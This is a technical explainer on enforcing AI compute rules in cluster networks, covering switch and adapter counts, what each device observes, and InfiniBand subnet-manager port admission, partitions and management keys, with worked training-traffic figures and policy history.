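# Enforcing AI compute rules at network switches or at server adapters

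## AI cluster networks and the rules to be enforced on them

An AI cluster is a group of servers joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. Each server holds several accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic of AI. Developers train the most advanced models on very large clusters, some with more than 100,000 accelerators. Training at that scale requires the network, so a regulator, a treaty body or a cloud operator could try to enforce limits on computing there. They could use either the switches, which pass data between servers, or the adapters, which connect each server to the network.

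Any such scheme involves a Prover, which owns or runs the cluster and must show that it keeps a rule, and a Verifier, the outside party that checks. These schemes are still mostly proposals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that chips already communicate at high speed within a group, but that no governance limit yet exists on bandwidth outside the group. The evidence for what networks could enforce therefore comes from cloud security practice, design studies, small prototypes and calculations.

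### Why training needs the network

An example with illustrative but realistic figures shows how much data servers exchange during training. A model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, is trained on a cluster of 128 servers with eight accelerators each. The eight accelerators in a server together hold one copy of the model, and each server works on its own share of the training data. At the end of a training step, each server has a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the model's error on that server's data. The gradients differ because the data differ, so the servers must average them before updating the parameters to keep the 128 copies of the model identical. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation that combines values from many accelerators and returns the result to all of them.

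At two bytes per parameter, one gradient takes up 60 gigabytes. In the common "ring" method the servers form a logical circle and cut the gradient into 128 pieces. The pieces travel round the circle once while each server adds its own values, and then a second time to distribute the finished sums. On each circuit a server sends 127 of the 128 pieces, so in total it sends

2 × (127/128) × 60 GB ≈ 119 GB

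and receives the same amount. (Some switches can do the adding themselves, using an NVIDIA technology called SHARP.)

If each accelerator has its own adapter running at 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or 50 gigabytes per second, the server as a whole can send 400 gigabytes per second, and the all-reduce takes at least 0.3 seconds. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, so a batch of 4 million tokens needs 7.2 × 10^17 operations. If the 1,024 accelerators each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, they finish this work in about 1.8 seconds, and software can overlap much of the communication with it. If each server instead has a single 100 Gbit/s link, the all-reduce takes 9.5 seconds and the accelerators are idle most of the time. A training run over a trillion tokens repeats the all-reduce 250,000 times.

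Developers split each copy of a larger model across several servers, which adds traffic within each training step. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, therefore call high-bandwidth connections essential for frontier training, though only "based on current training techniques". A network rule becomes less effective as developers find ways to train with less communication.

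### Three networks and the path of a packet

Oracle, which rents out AI clusters, distinguishes three networks in them. The front-end network links servers to storage, other cloud services and the internet. The back-end network, also called the scale-out or compute fabric, connects the servers to each other and carries the gradients in the example. The scale-up network is faster still and connects accelerators within a server or across a few servers, using technologies such as NVIDIA's NVLink.

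The back-end network relies on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server move data directly into the memory of another, including the memory of its accelerators, with little work for either main processor. The adapters carry out the transfer in hardware. A firewall in the server's operating system normally doesn't handle these packets, so the rules have to be enforced in the adapter or beyond it.

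An adapter reads gradient data from an accelerator's memory over the server's internal bus, splits it into packets of a few kilobytes and adds a header with the destination's address to each one. The packets travel by cable to a leaf switch, which connects directly to servers. If the destination is connected to the same leaf switch, the packets go straight to it. Otherwise they go to a spine switch, which connects leaf switches to each other, and then through the destination's leaf switch. The receiving adapter writes the data into the target accelerator's memory. Very large clusters add another layer of switches above the spine. Oracle puts the delay of an InfiniBand switch at about 500 nanoseconds, so a trip through leaf, spine and leaf adds roughly 1.5 microseconds.

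Traffic on the scale-up network does not go through these steps. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 racks, for example, NVLink connects 72 accelerators, which can exchange gradients without sending packets through a back-end adapter or a leaf switch. A rule enforced on the back-end network can therefore only govern how such groups communicate with each other.

Adapters differ in how much independence they have from the server they sit in:

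- A plain adapter moves data, performs RDMA and takes most of its settings from the server's software. Ethernet users call it a network interface card (NIC), and InfiniBand users a host channel adapter (HCA).
- A SuperNIC is NVIDIA's name for an adapter built for the back-end network of AI clusters. It adds hardware for controlling congestion and for handling packets that arrive out of order after taking different routes.
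- A data processing unit (DPU) has its own processor, memory and operating system. A cloud operator can run network policy on it that the server's main processor cannot change, provided the operator has locked the server out of the DPU's settings.

NVIDIA's usual server designs have a plain adapter or SuperNIC beside each accelerator for the back-end network, and one or two DPUs on the front-end network. The DPU is the device best suited to independent enforcement, so that device is often not on the gradients' path.

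There are two main kinds of back-end network. InfiniBand, which comes from supercomputing, has its own switches and a central controller, the subnet manager, that configures the network. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) carries the same kind of transfer on Ethernet equipment. The choice affects security. On Oracle's RoCE clusters, a server has no access to the back-end network until it has authenticated itself under 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to switch ports, and the system that controls admission is outside the network it protects. InfiniBand has no such admission step, and its subnet manager shares the network with the servers it manages. According to Oracle, this is because InfiniBand was designed for a single trusted organisation with many users, none of them hostile.

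### What a network could enforce

One possible rule limits how many accelerators can be joined. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs for this. In the fixed set, the manufacturer or assembler puts chips into a predefined pod, whose members communicate at high speed with each other and only very slowly with anything else. In the adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks another chip's identity before exchanging data with it. The number of partners is capped, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can raise the cap. Both designs place the check in the chips, but an adapter or switch could apply a similar test by refusing to forward packets. However, O'Gara and colleagues point out that adapters and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. Somebody therefore has to combine many partial reports to get a count for the whole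 cluster. That count also has to stay accurate as operators replace accelerators and network parts, which fail often in large clusters.

**A cap on bandwidth between groups.** This rule allows a cluster of any size but limits how much data can pass from one group of accelerators to another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and an external connection with enough bandwidth for a running model's output but too little for gradients. A server that generates 10,000 tokens per second sends about 40 kilobytes per second if each token takes four bytes, compared with 119 gigabytes for every training step in the example above. Scher and Thiergart think the cap would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring but no access to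 the Prover's code. They base this on a design study and did not build a working version.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more doubtful, citing research from Google DeepMind on training with two orders of magnitude less communication. In the example, a hundredfold reduction would cut the exchange over a single 100 Gbit/s link from 9.5 seconds to about 0.1 seconds. A cap that looks prohibitive for ordinary training could then hinder a determined Prover very little, if the resulting model is as good.

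Under a **duty to record traffic**, the Prover declares what it ran, and the Verifier compares the declaration with a record of what crossed the network. The rule doesn't block any traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps for this purpose. These are separate devices, vetted by both sides, that intercept data exchanged between AI chips. Analysts would use the record to check whether declared uses are accurate and whether a known cluster has also done undeclared work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also lists such taps among current governance proposals.

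Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the analysis as open research problems. Nobody has yet shown how to use captured traffic to establish that a cluster ran the claimed workload and nothing else. The 128 servers in the example together send about 15 terabytes in each step of roughly two seconds, so a practical recorder would probably have to sample the traffic or keep short digital fingerprints of it. Switches and adapters could keep their own records, but the Prover owns those devices, so a Verifier would need some reason to trust them.

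### Who might break the rule

How strong the enforcement must be depends on the opponent. The weakest of the three opponents considered here is a **tenant**, a customer who rents servers. On a "bare-metal" service, the tenant has full administrative control of the server and can send anything the adapter will transmit. Oracle designs for this case and assumes that tenants will try to forge identities and attack the network's management system. But the tenant cannot touch the switches or move cables, and the operator wants the rule enforced. Most of the practical evidence about network enforcement comes from this setting.

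A **cluster operator** is harder to stop. It has the switch passwords, the management software and the keys to the building, so it can hide a violation by reconfiguring a port, running an extra cable or replacing an adapter. It may not have to tamper with many devices. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised ones could act as a bridge that carries averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. For example, if the 128 servers split into two groups of 64, each group can add up its gradients internally and then exchange a single 60-gigabyte sum with the other. One server on each side, with its usual eight adapters, could pass that sum across in 0.15 seconds, plus the time needed to spread the result within each group. A mechanism that the operator must defeat on every chip does not have this weakness.

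A **state** can also use modified hardware, put pressure on suppliers and prepare for years. Scher and Thiergart assume well-resourced state actors throughout, and Baker and colleagues ask that verification work even against states determined to conceal violations. No switch or adapter on sale today comes with evidence that it would meet that test. Ansari argues for a more attainable standard, similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, in which tampering must leave evidence that inspectors can find but need not be impossible.

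### From the "fixed set" to adapters and switches

Governments included network speed in AI policy before anyone proposed enforcing rules on the network. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, early US export controls on AI chips relied too heavily on interconnect speed as a chokepoint. Manufacturers could understate the speed in their specifications, or sell chips with a "configurable" speed that buyers could change later.

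Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used networking speed to help decide which clusters their owners had to report, but did not limit how clusters could be connected. According to Ansari, the criterion covered clusters with networking above 100 Gbit/s and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, which corresponds to about 100,000 accelerators at 10^15 operations per second each. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed raising the networking figure to 300 Gbit/s. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters. A single 400 Gbit/s adapter link is faster than either networking figure, so in practice the computing threshold determined whether a modern AI cluster had to be reported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

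The proposal to build a limit into hardware came out of export control policy as well. Ansari traces one version to a US Commerce Department request for comment, which raised the possibility of limiting communication outside an authorised pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. If that limit applied to each chip, and each server in the example were its own pod, the all-reduce would take about 15 seconds instead of 0.3. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed the idea into the "fixed set", in which chips would communicate at full speed only with preauthorised partners and slowly with all others. The design was meant to help US exporters as much as to restrict buyers. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, explains that US companies could export small clusters, or devices such as gaming consoles that contain advanced chips,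 with less risk that a buyer would combine the chips into a supercomputer. Castro opposed building such controls into chips, because foreign customers would fear that the US government could shut down their machines, but he judged the fixed set much narrower and less controversial than a licence that a chip needs to keep working.

O'Gara and colleagues, again including Kulp, widened the idea in 2025 by counting network interface cards and switches, alongside accelerators, as possible governance hardware. They note that some mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers. This affects how soon a rule could take effect. Ansari rates networking limits built into chips as speculative, but rates limits on cluster size imposed through external infrastructure as near-term, meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research. O'Gara and colleagues do not settle which component should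 enforce the rules. Cluster management software already has the most complete information about how a cluster is connected, but they doubt that a regulator could rely on it, since an unwilling operator might tamper with it cheaply.

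## Counting the switches and adapters and tracing what each sees

A cluster has fewer switches than adapters, so a Verifier who relies on the switches has fewer devices to inspect and protect. This advantage is large if the alternative is to secure every adapter separately, but much smaller if one trusted component in each server could enforce the rule for all of that server's adapters.

### How many switches a cluster needs

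Large training clusters usually have a non-blocking network, in which all adapters can send at full speed at once. Each leaf switch therefore needs as much capacity towards the spine switches as it has towards the servers. The calculation below assumes every switch has k ports (sockets for cables), all running at the same speed.

With two layers of switches, or tiers, each leaf switch uses k/2 ports for adapters and k/2 for spine switches, with one cable to each spine switch. The network therefore has k/2 spine switches. Each of them has k ports and can reach k leaf switches, so at its largest the network has

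k × k/2 = k²/2 adapters and k + k/2 = 3k/2 switches.

A bigger cluster needs a third tier of core switches. Engineers group the lower two tiers into blocks, each with k/2 leaf switches and k/2 spine switches. A spine switch now uses half its ports for the leaf switches in its block and half for core switches, so each block has k²/4 adapters below it and k²/4 cables to the core. A core switch takes one cable from each block, which allows k blocks and requires k²/4 core switches. The totals are

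k × k²/4 = k³/4 adapters and k × k + k²/4 = 5k²/4 switches.

With 64-port switches and servers that each have eight accelerators and eight back-end adapters, a two-tier network connects 2,048 adapters in 256 servers and needs 96 switches, 64 of them leaf switches. A three-tier network connects 65,536 adapters in 8,192 servers and needs 5,120 switches. The two-tier network has about 21 adapters but only 2.7 servers per switch, and the three-tier network has about 13 adapters and 1.6 servers per switch.

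In general, a network of k-port switches has k/3 adapters per switch with two tiers and k/5 with three. The advantage of having fewer switches than adapters shrinks with a third tier and grows with more ports per switch. If these servers used 40-port switches in three tiers, the cluster would have as many switches as servers.

A Verifier who only wants to observe traffic can ignore the upper tiers, because every adapter's cable should end at a leaf switch. Each leaf switch serves 32 adapters, the number in four servers, regardless of how many tiers are above it. The Verifier would still have to confirm that no adapter is cabled to anything else.

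### Counts in published designs

Manufacturers publish recommended designs that customers can copy, though actual clusters may differ. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for servers with H200 accelerators matches the formulas exactly. It uses 64 leaf and 32 spine switches for 256 servers. The 128-server cluster used earlier to illustrate training traffic would need 32 leaf and 16 spine switches. At 512 servers, the design adds a core tier and the total rises to 320 switches, more than three times the 96 needed for 256 servers.

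Newer switches have more ports. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for Rubin NVL8 describes a cluster of 1,152 servers, also with eight accelerators each, connected by 128 leaf and 64 spine switches in two tiers. (A companion page lists 72 spine switches for the same size.) Each leaf switch has 72 cables to servers and 72 to spine switches, so k is 144. With 64-port switches, the same cluster would need three tiers and 720 switches.

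Rack-scale systems can need more switches than the formula gives. A GB200 NVL72 rack holds 18 thin servers called "compute trays", each with four accelerators and four back-end adapters. For 9,216 accelerators, which fill 128 racks, NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for this system lists 512 leaf, 384 spine and 144 core switches. The total is higher because each leaf switch serves only 18 adapters, one from the same position in each tray of a single rack.

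| Design | Accelerators | Servers or trays | Back-end switches | Adapter ports per switch | Servers or trays per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 servers, two tiers | 2,048 | 256 | 96 | 21.3 | 2.7 |
| H200 servers, three tiers | 16,384 | 2,048 | 1,280 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| Rubin NVL8 servers, two tiers | 9,216 | 1,152 | 192 | 48 | 6 |
| GB200 NVL72 racks, three tiers | 9,216 | 2,304 | 1,040 | 8.9 | 2.2 |

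The comparison reverses if the Verifier treats a rack as one sealed unit, because the GB200 design has eight back-end switches per rack. Switches can also take up more room than the accelerators. Router Jockey's *What NFD40 Taught Me About AI Networking*, a network engineer's account of an industry event, describes a 512-accelerator design with four racks of accelerators and eight of switches. Denser switches from the manufacturer Arista would reduce the eight switch racks to two.

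NVIDIA's current rack-scale system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has twice as many back-end adapters per accelerator as its predecessor (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). According to NVIDIA, each of the system's 18 trays holds eight of these adapters, so a rack has 144. A cluster of 128 such racks would have 18,432 back-end adapters in the same 2,304 trays. A scheme that relies on the adapters would have to secure twice as many devices as in the GB200 design for the same number of accelerators.

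Two other design choices change the counts. AMD's *Reference Cluster Design Architecture* (2025) recommends 16% more capacity above the leaf switches than below them, so a 64-port leaf switch would serve about 30 adapters instead of 32. Some networks have two "planes", which are separate sets of switches that each carry half of every adapter's traffic. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, which describes a dual-plane system, explains that a two-tier network can hold twice as many servers because the planes do not connect to each other at a core layer.

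A full inventory must also include the front-end network. Router Jockey counts two more connections per server for users and storage, which brings the 2,048-accelerator cluster to 2,560 server-facing ports. The extra 512 ports have less total bandwidth than the back-end ports, but a Prover could send gradients through them if the rule covered only the back-end network.

### What each device can observe

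The traffic a Verifier can observe at a leaf switch depends on how the operator has wired the servers. AMD describes two arrangements. In a "tree" network, all of a server's adapters connect to the same leaf switch. In a "rail" network, the adapters for accelerator 1 in every server connect to one leaf switch, those for accelerator 2 to another, and so on. With 64-port switches, a leaf switch in a tree network carries all the back-end traffic of four servers. In a rail network it carries one-eighth of the traffic of 32 servers, so the Verifier needs records from eight leaf switches to reconstruct what one server sent.

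Rail wiring is common in training clusters because it keeps much of the traffic off the spine. In an example from Nokia (2026), accelerator 0 in one server sends data to accelerator 3 in another. The data first crosses the scale-up network inside the first server to that server's accelerator 3. It then leaves through accelerator 3's adapter and passes through a single leaf switch to its destination. Neither the spine switches nor accelerator 0's adapter handles the data. A log at the sending adapter would show traffic from accelerator 3, although the data came from accelerator 0.

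A whole training job can therefore run without using a spine switch. Eight 64-port leaf switches connect 32 servers, or 256 accelerators. Each accelerator can exchange gradients with those in the same position in the other servers, and the scale-up network inside each server carries the remaining traffic. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes the Rubin NVL8 design, in which a group of this kind has 72 servers and 576 accelerators. A Verifier who monitored only the spine switches could miss a job of that size.

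| Device or software | Data traffic it handles | Traffic that stays under one leaf switch | Traffic between leaf switches | Traffic inside a scale-up network | Knowledge of the wider network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf switch | All packets on its own ports | Yes | Yes, for its own adapters | No | Devices on its own ports |
| Spine switch | Packets routed through it | No | Only the share it carries | No | Switches on its own ports |
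| Subnet manager (InfiniBand only) | None | Routes, but no data | Routes, but no data | No | Map of all connected devices and links |
| Adapter | Packets its own server sends or receives through it | Yes, for its own packets | Yes, for its own packets | No | Its own communication partners |

Leaf switches already read much of what a Verifier would want to record. To spread traffic over several paths, Nokia's switches read each packet's source and destination addresses and the fields that identify its queue pair (the send and receive queues behind an RDMA connection). They also measure the load on their links, by default every five microseconds. A Verifier would need the switches to store this information as well as use it to choose paths. The stored record would show which adapters communicated and how much data they exchanged, but not directly whether the data were gradients or the intermediate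 results of a model answering users.

The load balancing also limits what a Verifier can learn from any one spine switch. In the 96-switch network, packets between two leaf switches can take any of 32 routes, and the switches may move a connection to another route when a link becomes congested. A Verifier could estimate total traffic from a sample taken at a few spine switches, but could not rely on that sample to find a particular exchange.

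An adapter has more detail about its own traffic, because it carries out the transfers and must identify the region of memory each one reads or writes. It also handles data that bypasses the declared switches on an undeclared cable, such as a direct link to another server. But each record covers only one adapter. To reconstruct the activity of the 2,048-accelerator cluster, the Verifier would have to combine the records of practically all 2,048 adapters, because leaving out any two would hide whatever those two sent each other.

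The subnet manager, by contrast, discovers every switch, adapter and link on an InfiniBand network and computes the routes, so its map is the quickest way to count connected devices. But data packets do not pass through it. In the Rubin NVL8 design, the servers that run UFM, NVIDIA's network management software, attach to a few dedicated switch ports. Monitoring software can read the traffic counters on other ports, but byte totals do not show who exchanged the data. The map also depends on what devices report about themselves, and it leaves out anything that isn't connected to the network.

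Many clusters have no subnet manager. Router Jockey reports that 40% of the clusters run by customers of Netris, a network automation company, use InfiniBand. Ethernet clusters need other management software, which may not offer a single map either. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) explains that Google's Virgo network, which connects its TPU accelerators, has several planes with independent control domains. The Verifier would have to combine information from each domain. The operator's view can still be very detailed. Virgo provides measurements at intervals of less than a millisecond and automatically identifies servers that slow down a job, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*.

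### Traffic inside a scale-up network

Cloud operators already have to deal with traffic that stays inside a scale-up network and so bypasses the back-end switches and adapters. Nokia warns that accelerators in the same server can communicate without the external network, so the switches can only partly separate customers who share a server.

The hidden NVLink connections are also the fastest. Each accelerator in a GB300 NVL72 rack can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, according to NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture*, and 100 gigabytes per second through its back-end adapter.

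The 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example shows how much training could take place entirely on such links. Training it on a trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 operations. The times in the table again assume that each accelerator sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Newer accelerators are faster, so the real times would be shorter.

| Scale-up network | Accelerators | Time for the example run |
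|---|---|---|
| Server with eight accelerators | 8 | 651 days |
| NVIDIA NVL72 rack | 72 | 72 days |
| NVIDIA NVL144 (planned) | 144 | 36 days |
| NVIDIA NVL576 (planned) | 576 | 9 days |
| NVIDIA NVL1152 (planned) | 1,152 | 4.5 days |
| Google TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | 13 hours |

According to NVIDIA's announcements, the planned NVL576 will join eight racks into one NVLink network, and the NVL1152 will follow with a later generation of accelerators.

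These sizes matter for the choice of rule. Scher and Thiergart's example of a bandwidth cap allowed fast links among 128 chips. An NVL72 rack fits within that limit, but an NVL144 system would exceed it without using a back-end switch. A TPU 8t superpod exceeds a much higher limit, the 10^20 operations per second in President Biden's revoked reporting rule for clusters. Gupta and Mugazambi give each chip a peak of 12.6 × 10^15 operations per second at 4-bit precision, so the superpod's 9,600 chips reach 1.2 × 10^20. Virgo can link more than 134,000 of these chips, or about 14 superpods. Its switches carry the traffic between superpods but not the traffic on the direct links inside them.

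A Verifier could extend the monitoring to the scale-up network. In the 128-rack GB200 cluster, this would add 1,152 NVLink switch trays, nine per rack, and bring the total to 2,192 switching devices, almost as many as the 2,304 compute trays. The equipment would also need new functions. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya (2026) considers copying traffic from copper links such as NVLink with either a modified switch chip or a modified signal repeater in the cable path. Both need the manufacturer's cooperation, and nacicankaya expects at least a year of work before production could begin.

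Counting may be enough for a rule that only limits group size. The NVLink cables of an NVL72 run through a preassembled unit at the back of the rack, so an inspector can find the largest possible group by counting the accelerators in the rack. This will be harder with the NVL576, which will use optical links between racks. The inspector would have to check which racks the operator has connected and whether the connections have changed since the last visit.

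### Optical circuit switches

Google's TPU 8t superpod has no equivalent of an NVLink switch. Its chips form a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip has direct links to its neighbours and the two ends of every row connect to each other. Chips pass data from neighbour to neighbour, and Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that the longest trip in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips takes 16 steps. Because the TPUs forward the data themselves, the Verifier has no separate packet switch inside the pod to inspect or configure.

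Google uses optical circuit switches in its pods. An optical circuit switch joins one fibre to another and lets the light pass straight through, whereas an ordinary switch converts the light into an electrical signal, reads each packet's address and sends the packet to the right port. Amin Vahdat, who heads Google's AI infrastructure, said in an interview reported by 张 in *谷歌AI基建主管谈* that the original design steers the light with tiny movable mirrors. If a rack of TPUs fails, the switch can redirect its connections to a spare rack within milliseconds. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* also lists optical circuit switching among the features that keep TPU 8t running when parts fail.

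The software that sets this kind of switch's mirrors determines which parts of the pod have a path to each other. A reliable log of the settings would show a Verifier which groups of chips could have exchanged data at any moment, though not whether they did. Unlike a leaf switch, this switch does not read packets, so it cannot record addresses or block traffic to a particular destination.

The settings could in principle also enforce a limit. In Google's TPU 8i, a system designed mainly for running models, copper cables join 32 chips into a group, and optical circuit switches join up to 36 groups into a pod. If the optical switches made no connections between groups, the largest scale-up network would have 32 chips instead of more than 1,000. Google chose this layout to reduce delays, and nobody appears to have tested it as a control on cluster size. The chips could also still communicate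 through the data centre's ordinary network, so the limit would work only if a rule covered that network too.

The switches are fast enough that a Prover could join two groups for a night's training and restore the declared layout before an inspector arrived, without moving a cable. The Verifier would need a continuous log from a controller that the Prover could not alter. Until recently that Prover would have been Google, but Vahdat (2026) writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that customers can now install TPUs in their own data centres. A Verifier may therefore have to arrange this logging with many operators.

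## Admitting ports through the subnet manager

A device on an InfiniBand network can exchange data with the rest of the cluster only after the subnet manager gives it an address, adds it to the switches' routes and activates its port. The manager could enforce a rule on cluster size by activating only the ports on an approved list. Existing managers can already do this, but with their usual settings they admit any working device. The evidence on how well the method works comes from product manuals and Oracle's description of how it secures its own clusters.

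### How a port joins the network

When a subnet manager starts up, no device has an address and the switches have no routes. As O'Reilly's *Scenario*, part of a handbook on InfiniBand, explains, the manager begins with "directed-route" packets. Each of these contains a list of the switch ports it should pass through, so it needs no address. They belong to a class called subnet management packets (SMPs), which managers use to query and configure devices. The manager then takes these steps:

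1. It asks the nearest switch about itself and its ports, queries whatever is connected to them, and continues outwards until it has a map of the network. Each device reports whether it is a switch or an adapter and gives its GUID (globally unique identifier), a 64-bit number stored in its flash memory.
2. It assigns a local identifier to each adapter port and each switch. Packets use this number as their destination address.
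3. It calculates routes. In the basic method of OpenSM, an open-source subnet manager, each switch sends packets for a given address through the port that needs the fewest hops. If several ports are equal, OpenSM chooses the one with the fewest addresses assigned so far, according to its manual, Debian's *OPENSM(8)*. It then writes these choices into the switch's forwarding table.
4. It writes partition keys into the adapter and, if the switches also check partitions, into the switch port at the other end of the cable.
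5. It activates the port. Until then, the link carries only management packets, so the new device cannot send gradients.

After this, the manager keeps checking for changes. NVIDIA's *UFM Subnet Manager Default Properties* gives a default interval of 10 seconds between these "sweeps". A switch can also alert the manager when a port changes state, and the manager then searches the network again.

NVIDIA's publications conflict on how far to trust what devices report about themselves. *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* says that GUIDs are hard-coded and that spoofing is "nearly impossible". But *Security in InfiniBand*, a more detailed guide, warns that an untrusted adapter could report a false GUID or claim to be a switch. Oracle found that a customer with full control of a server can change its adapter's GUID. A Verifier should therefore not trust a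 GUID without checking it.

### Which ports may communicate

An active port can exchange data only with ports in the same partition. Every data packet contains a 16-bit partition key (P_Key). The lower 15 bits identify the partition, and the top bit shows whether the sender is a "full" or a "limited" member. Two ports in the same partition can communicate if at least one of them is a full member.

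The receiving adapter discards packets with the wrong key, and the leaf switch can make the same check on each port that connects to a server. An application on the server can only select a key from the table that the subnet manager has written into the adapter.

All devices belong to a default partition, which the manager uses to reach them. NVIDIA's *Partitioning* explains that adapters are full members of this partition unless an administrator changes the setting. Any two full members can exchange data through it, even if the administrator has also put them in separate partitions. A size limit based on partitions therefore works only if adapters are limited members of the default partition.

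Partition checks also do not apply to SMPs. A server outside a partition cannot send data into it but could still send commands to switches and adapters. InfiniBand relies on management keys to stop those commands.

### A cap of 256 ports

Suppose a rule allows a Prover to connect 256 server ports. The Prover has 32 servers with eight accelerators each, and every accelerator has its own single-port adapter. Eight 64-port leaf switches connect the servers. A ninth leaf switch connects two management servers, one active and one on standby, and has 30 server-facing ports free. Each leaf switch has four cables to each of eight spine switches.

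The approved wiring goes into a topology file, which the subnet manager compares with the network it finds. NVIDIA's *OpenSM Static Topology Configuration REST API* gives sample entries such as this one:

`0xb83fd2030080302e,26,0xf452140300280040,1,Any,Active`

The entry means that port 26 of the switch with the first GUID connects to port 1 of the device with the second GUID. "Any" accepts either type of device, so a Verifier would want the entry to specify an adapter. "Active" allows the link to work. The alternatives are "Disabled" and "No-discover".

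NVIDIA's sample lists each link between switches twice, once from each end, and each adapter link once. The Prover's file would have 834 entries: 256 for server adapters, two for the management servers and 576 for the 288 cables between switches.

A second file defines the partitions. In shortened form it would contain:

```
Default=0x7fff : ALL=limited, SELF=full ;
Capped=0x0100, defmember=full : GUID-1, ..., GUID-128 ;
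Capped=0x0100, defmember=full : GUID-129, ..., GUID-256 ;
```

The first line lets the manager reach every device but stops the servers from using the default partition to communicate with each other. The other two lines put the 256 approved adapters in their own partition. The list takes two lines because NVIDIA's software limits a line to 4,096 characters, and 256 GUIDs take up almost 4,900.

The limit is 256 only because the lists have 256 server entries, and neither file sets a maximum. The Verifier therefore has to count the entries, confirm that both files name the same adapters and repeat the check after every change.

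Suppose the Prover connects a 257th server adapter to a free port on the ninth leaf switch. The switch detects a signal and alerts the manager, which finds no entry for the link. According to NVIDIA, the manager should notify the network management software and leave the device unconfigured, either ignoring or isolating it. Oracle's manager disables any link that does not match the file. Under both policies, the adapter gets no address, route or partition key. It also has no access before the manager reacts, because its port was never active. Disabling the link is safer, since an ignored device might still be able to send management packets.

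The outcome is different if the Prover changes an adapter's GUID or has access to the files:

| Prover's action | Result with the topology file in use |
|---|---|
| Connects an adapter with a new GUID to a free port | The manager ignores, isolates or disables it |
| Connects an adapter with a copied GUID to a free port | The manager disables that port; the original adapter keeps working |
| Replaces an approved adapter with one that has a new GUID | The port stops working until an administrator updates the files |
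| Replaces an approved adapter with one that has a copied GUID | The manager accepts it |
| Adds the 257th adapter to both files | The manager accepts it |

A copied GUID on a replacement adapter does not increase the number of ports, but it means the Verifier cannot use the file to prove which hardware is present. An edited file is a more serious problem for the cap. Adapters fail and need routine replacement, and NVIDIA provides a command that updates the file to match the new hardware. Another command generates a complete file from whatever is connected. An administrator could use it to approve the 257th adapter, so the cap depends on who can issue these commands.

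A Verifier could compare the approved file with the network by requesting NVIDIA's full difference report, which lists added, removed and changed links. NVIDIA also offers a shorter report for replaced adapters, but it omits new links, so it would not show the 257th port.

Deleting the files would also remove the cap. If the topology file is missing or empty, the manager goes back to configuring everything it finds. If OpenSM cannot read the partition file, it makes every port a full member of the default partition. These fallbacks keep a network running after an administrator's mistake, but a governance scheme would need the manager to stop admitting ports in these cases.

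The Prover could also divide a larger cluster into partitions of 256 ports, such as eight partitions for the 2,048-adapter network described earlier. The topology file would list all 2,048 adapters, and only the partition tables would keep the groups apart. InfiniBand allows an adapter to belong to several partitions, so an adapter in two of them could act as the kind of bridge already described. The Verifier would have to check that no server adapter appears in more than one partition's list.

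The number of accelerators a port cap allows also depends on the ratio of adapters to accelerators. With one adapter per accelerator, a cap of 256 ports allows 256 accelerators. The Vera Rubin system has two adapters per accelerator, so the same cap would allow only 128. To fit more accelerators under the cap, a Prover could connect several through one adapter, but their communication would be slower.

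### Keys that protect the configuration

The limit would be useless if any server could send an SMP telling a switch to admit another port. Each device can therefore hold a 64-bit management key (M_Key). The device compares its key with the one in every configuration command, and if they differ, it drops the command and can alert the manager.

InfiniBand keys are access tokens and, as NVIDIA explains, play no part in cryptographic operations. A sender with the right M_Key has shown that it knows the number, but has not proved which device it is or who controls it. The key travels inside the packet, so anyone who can read the link can copy and reuse it. The danger is that somebody reads or leaks the key, since guessing a 64-bit key at a million attempts per second would take almost 300,000 years on average.

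Using a different key for each port limits the damage from a leak. NVIDIA's *Security Features* describes how the manager calculates each key from the port's GUID and a secret starting value. The manager can also replace the keys at regular intervals, using fresh random data, but only on devices that support two keys at once. It logs attempts to use a wrong key, but if the same sender keeps trying, it logs only certain attempts, such as the 10th, 20th, 50th and 100th. A Verifier should therefore not treat the number of log entries as the number of attempts.

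How well the M_Key protects a device also depends on its protection level. At level 0, a device rejects unauthorised changes but reveals its M_Key to anyone who asks for its port settings. Level 1 hides the key, and level 2 also rejects queries that don't include it. OpenSM uses level 0 unless an administrator chooses another, whereas NVIDIA's manager changes level 0 to level 2 when each port has its own key.

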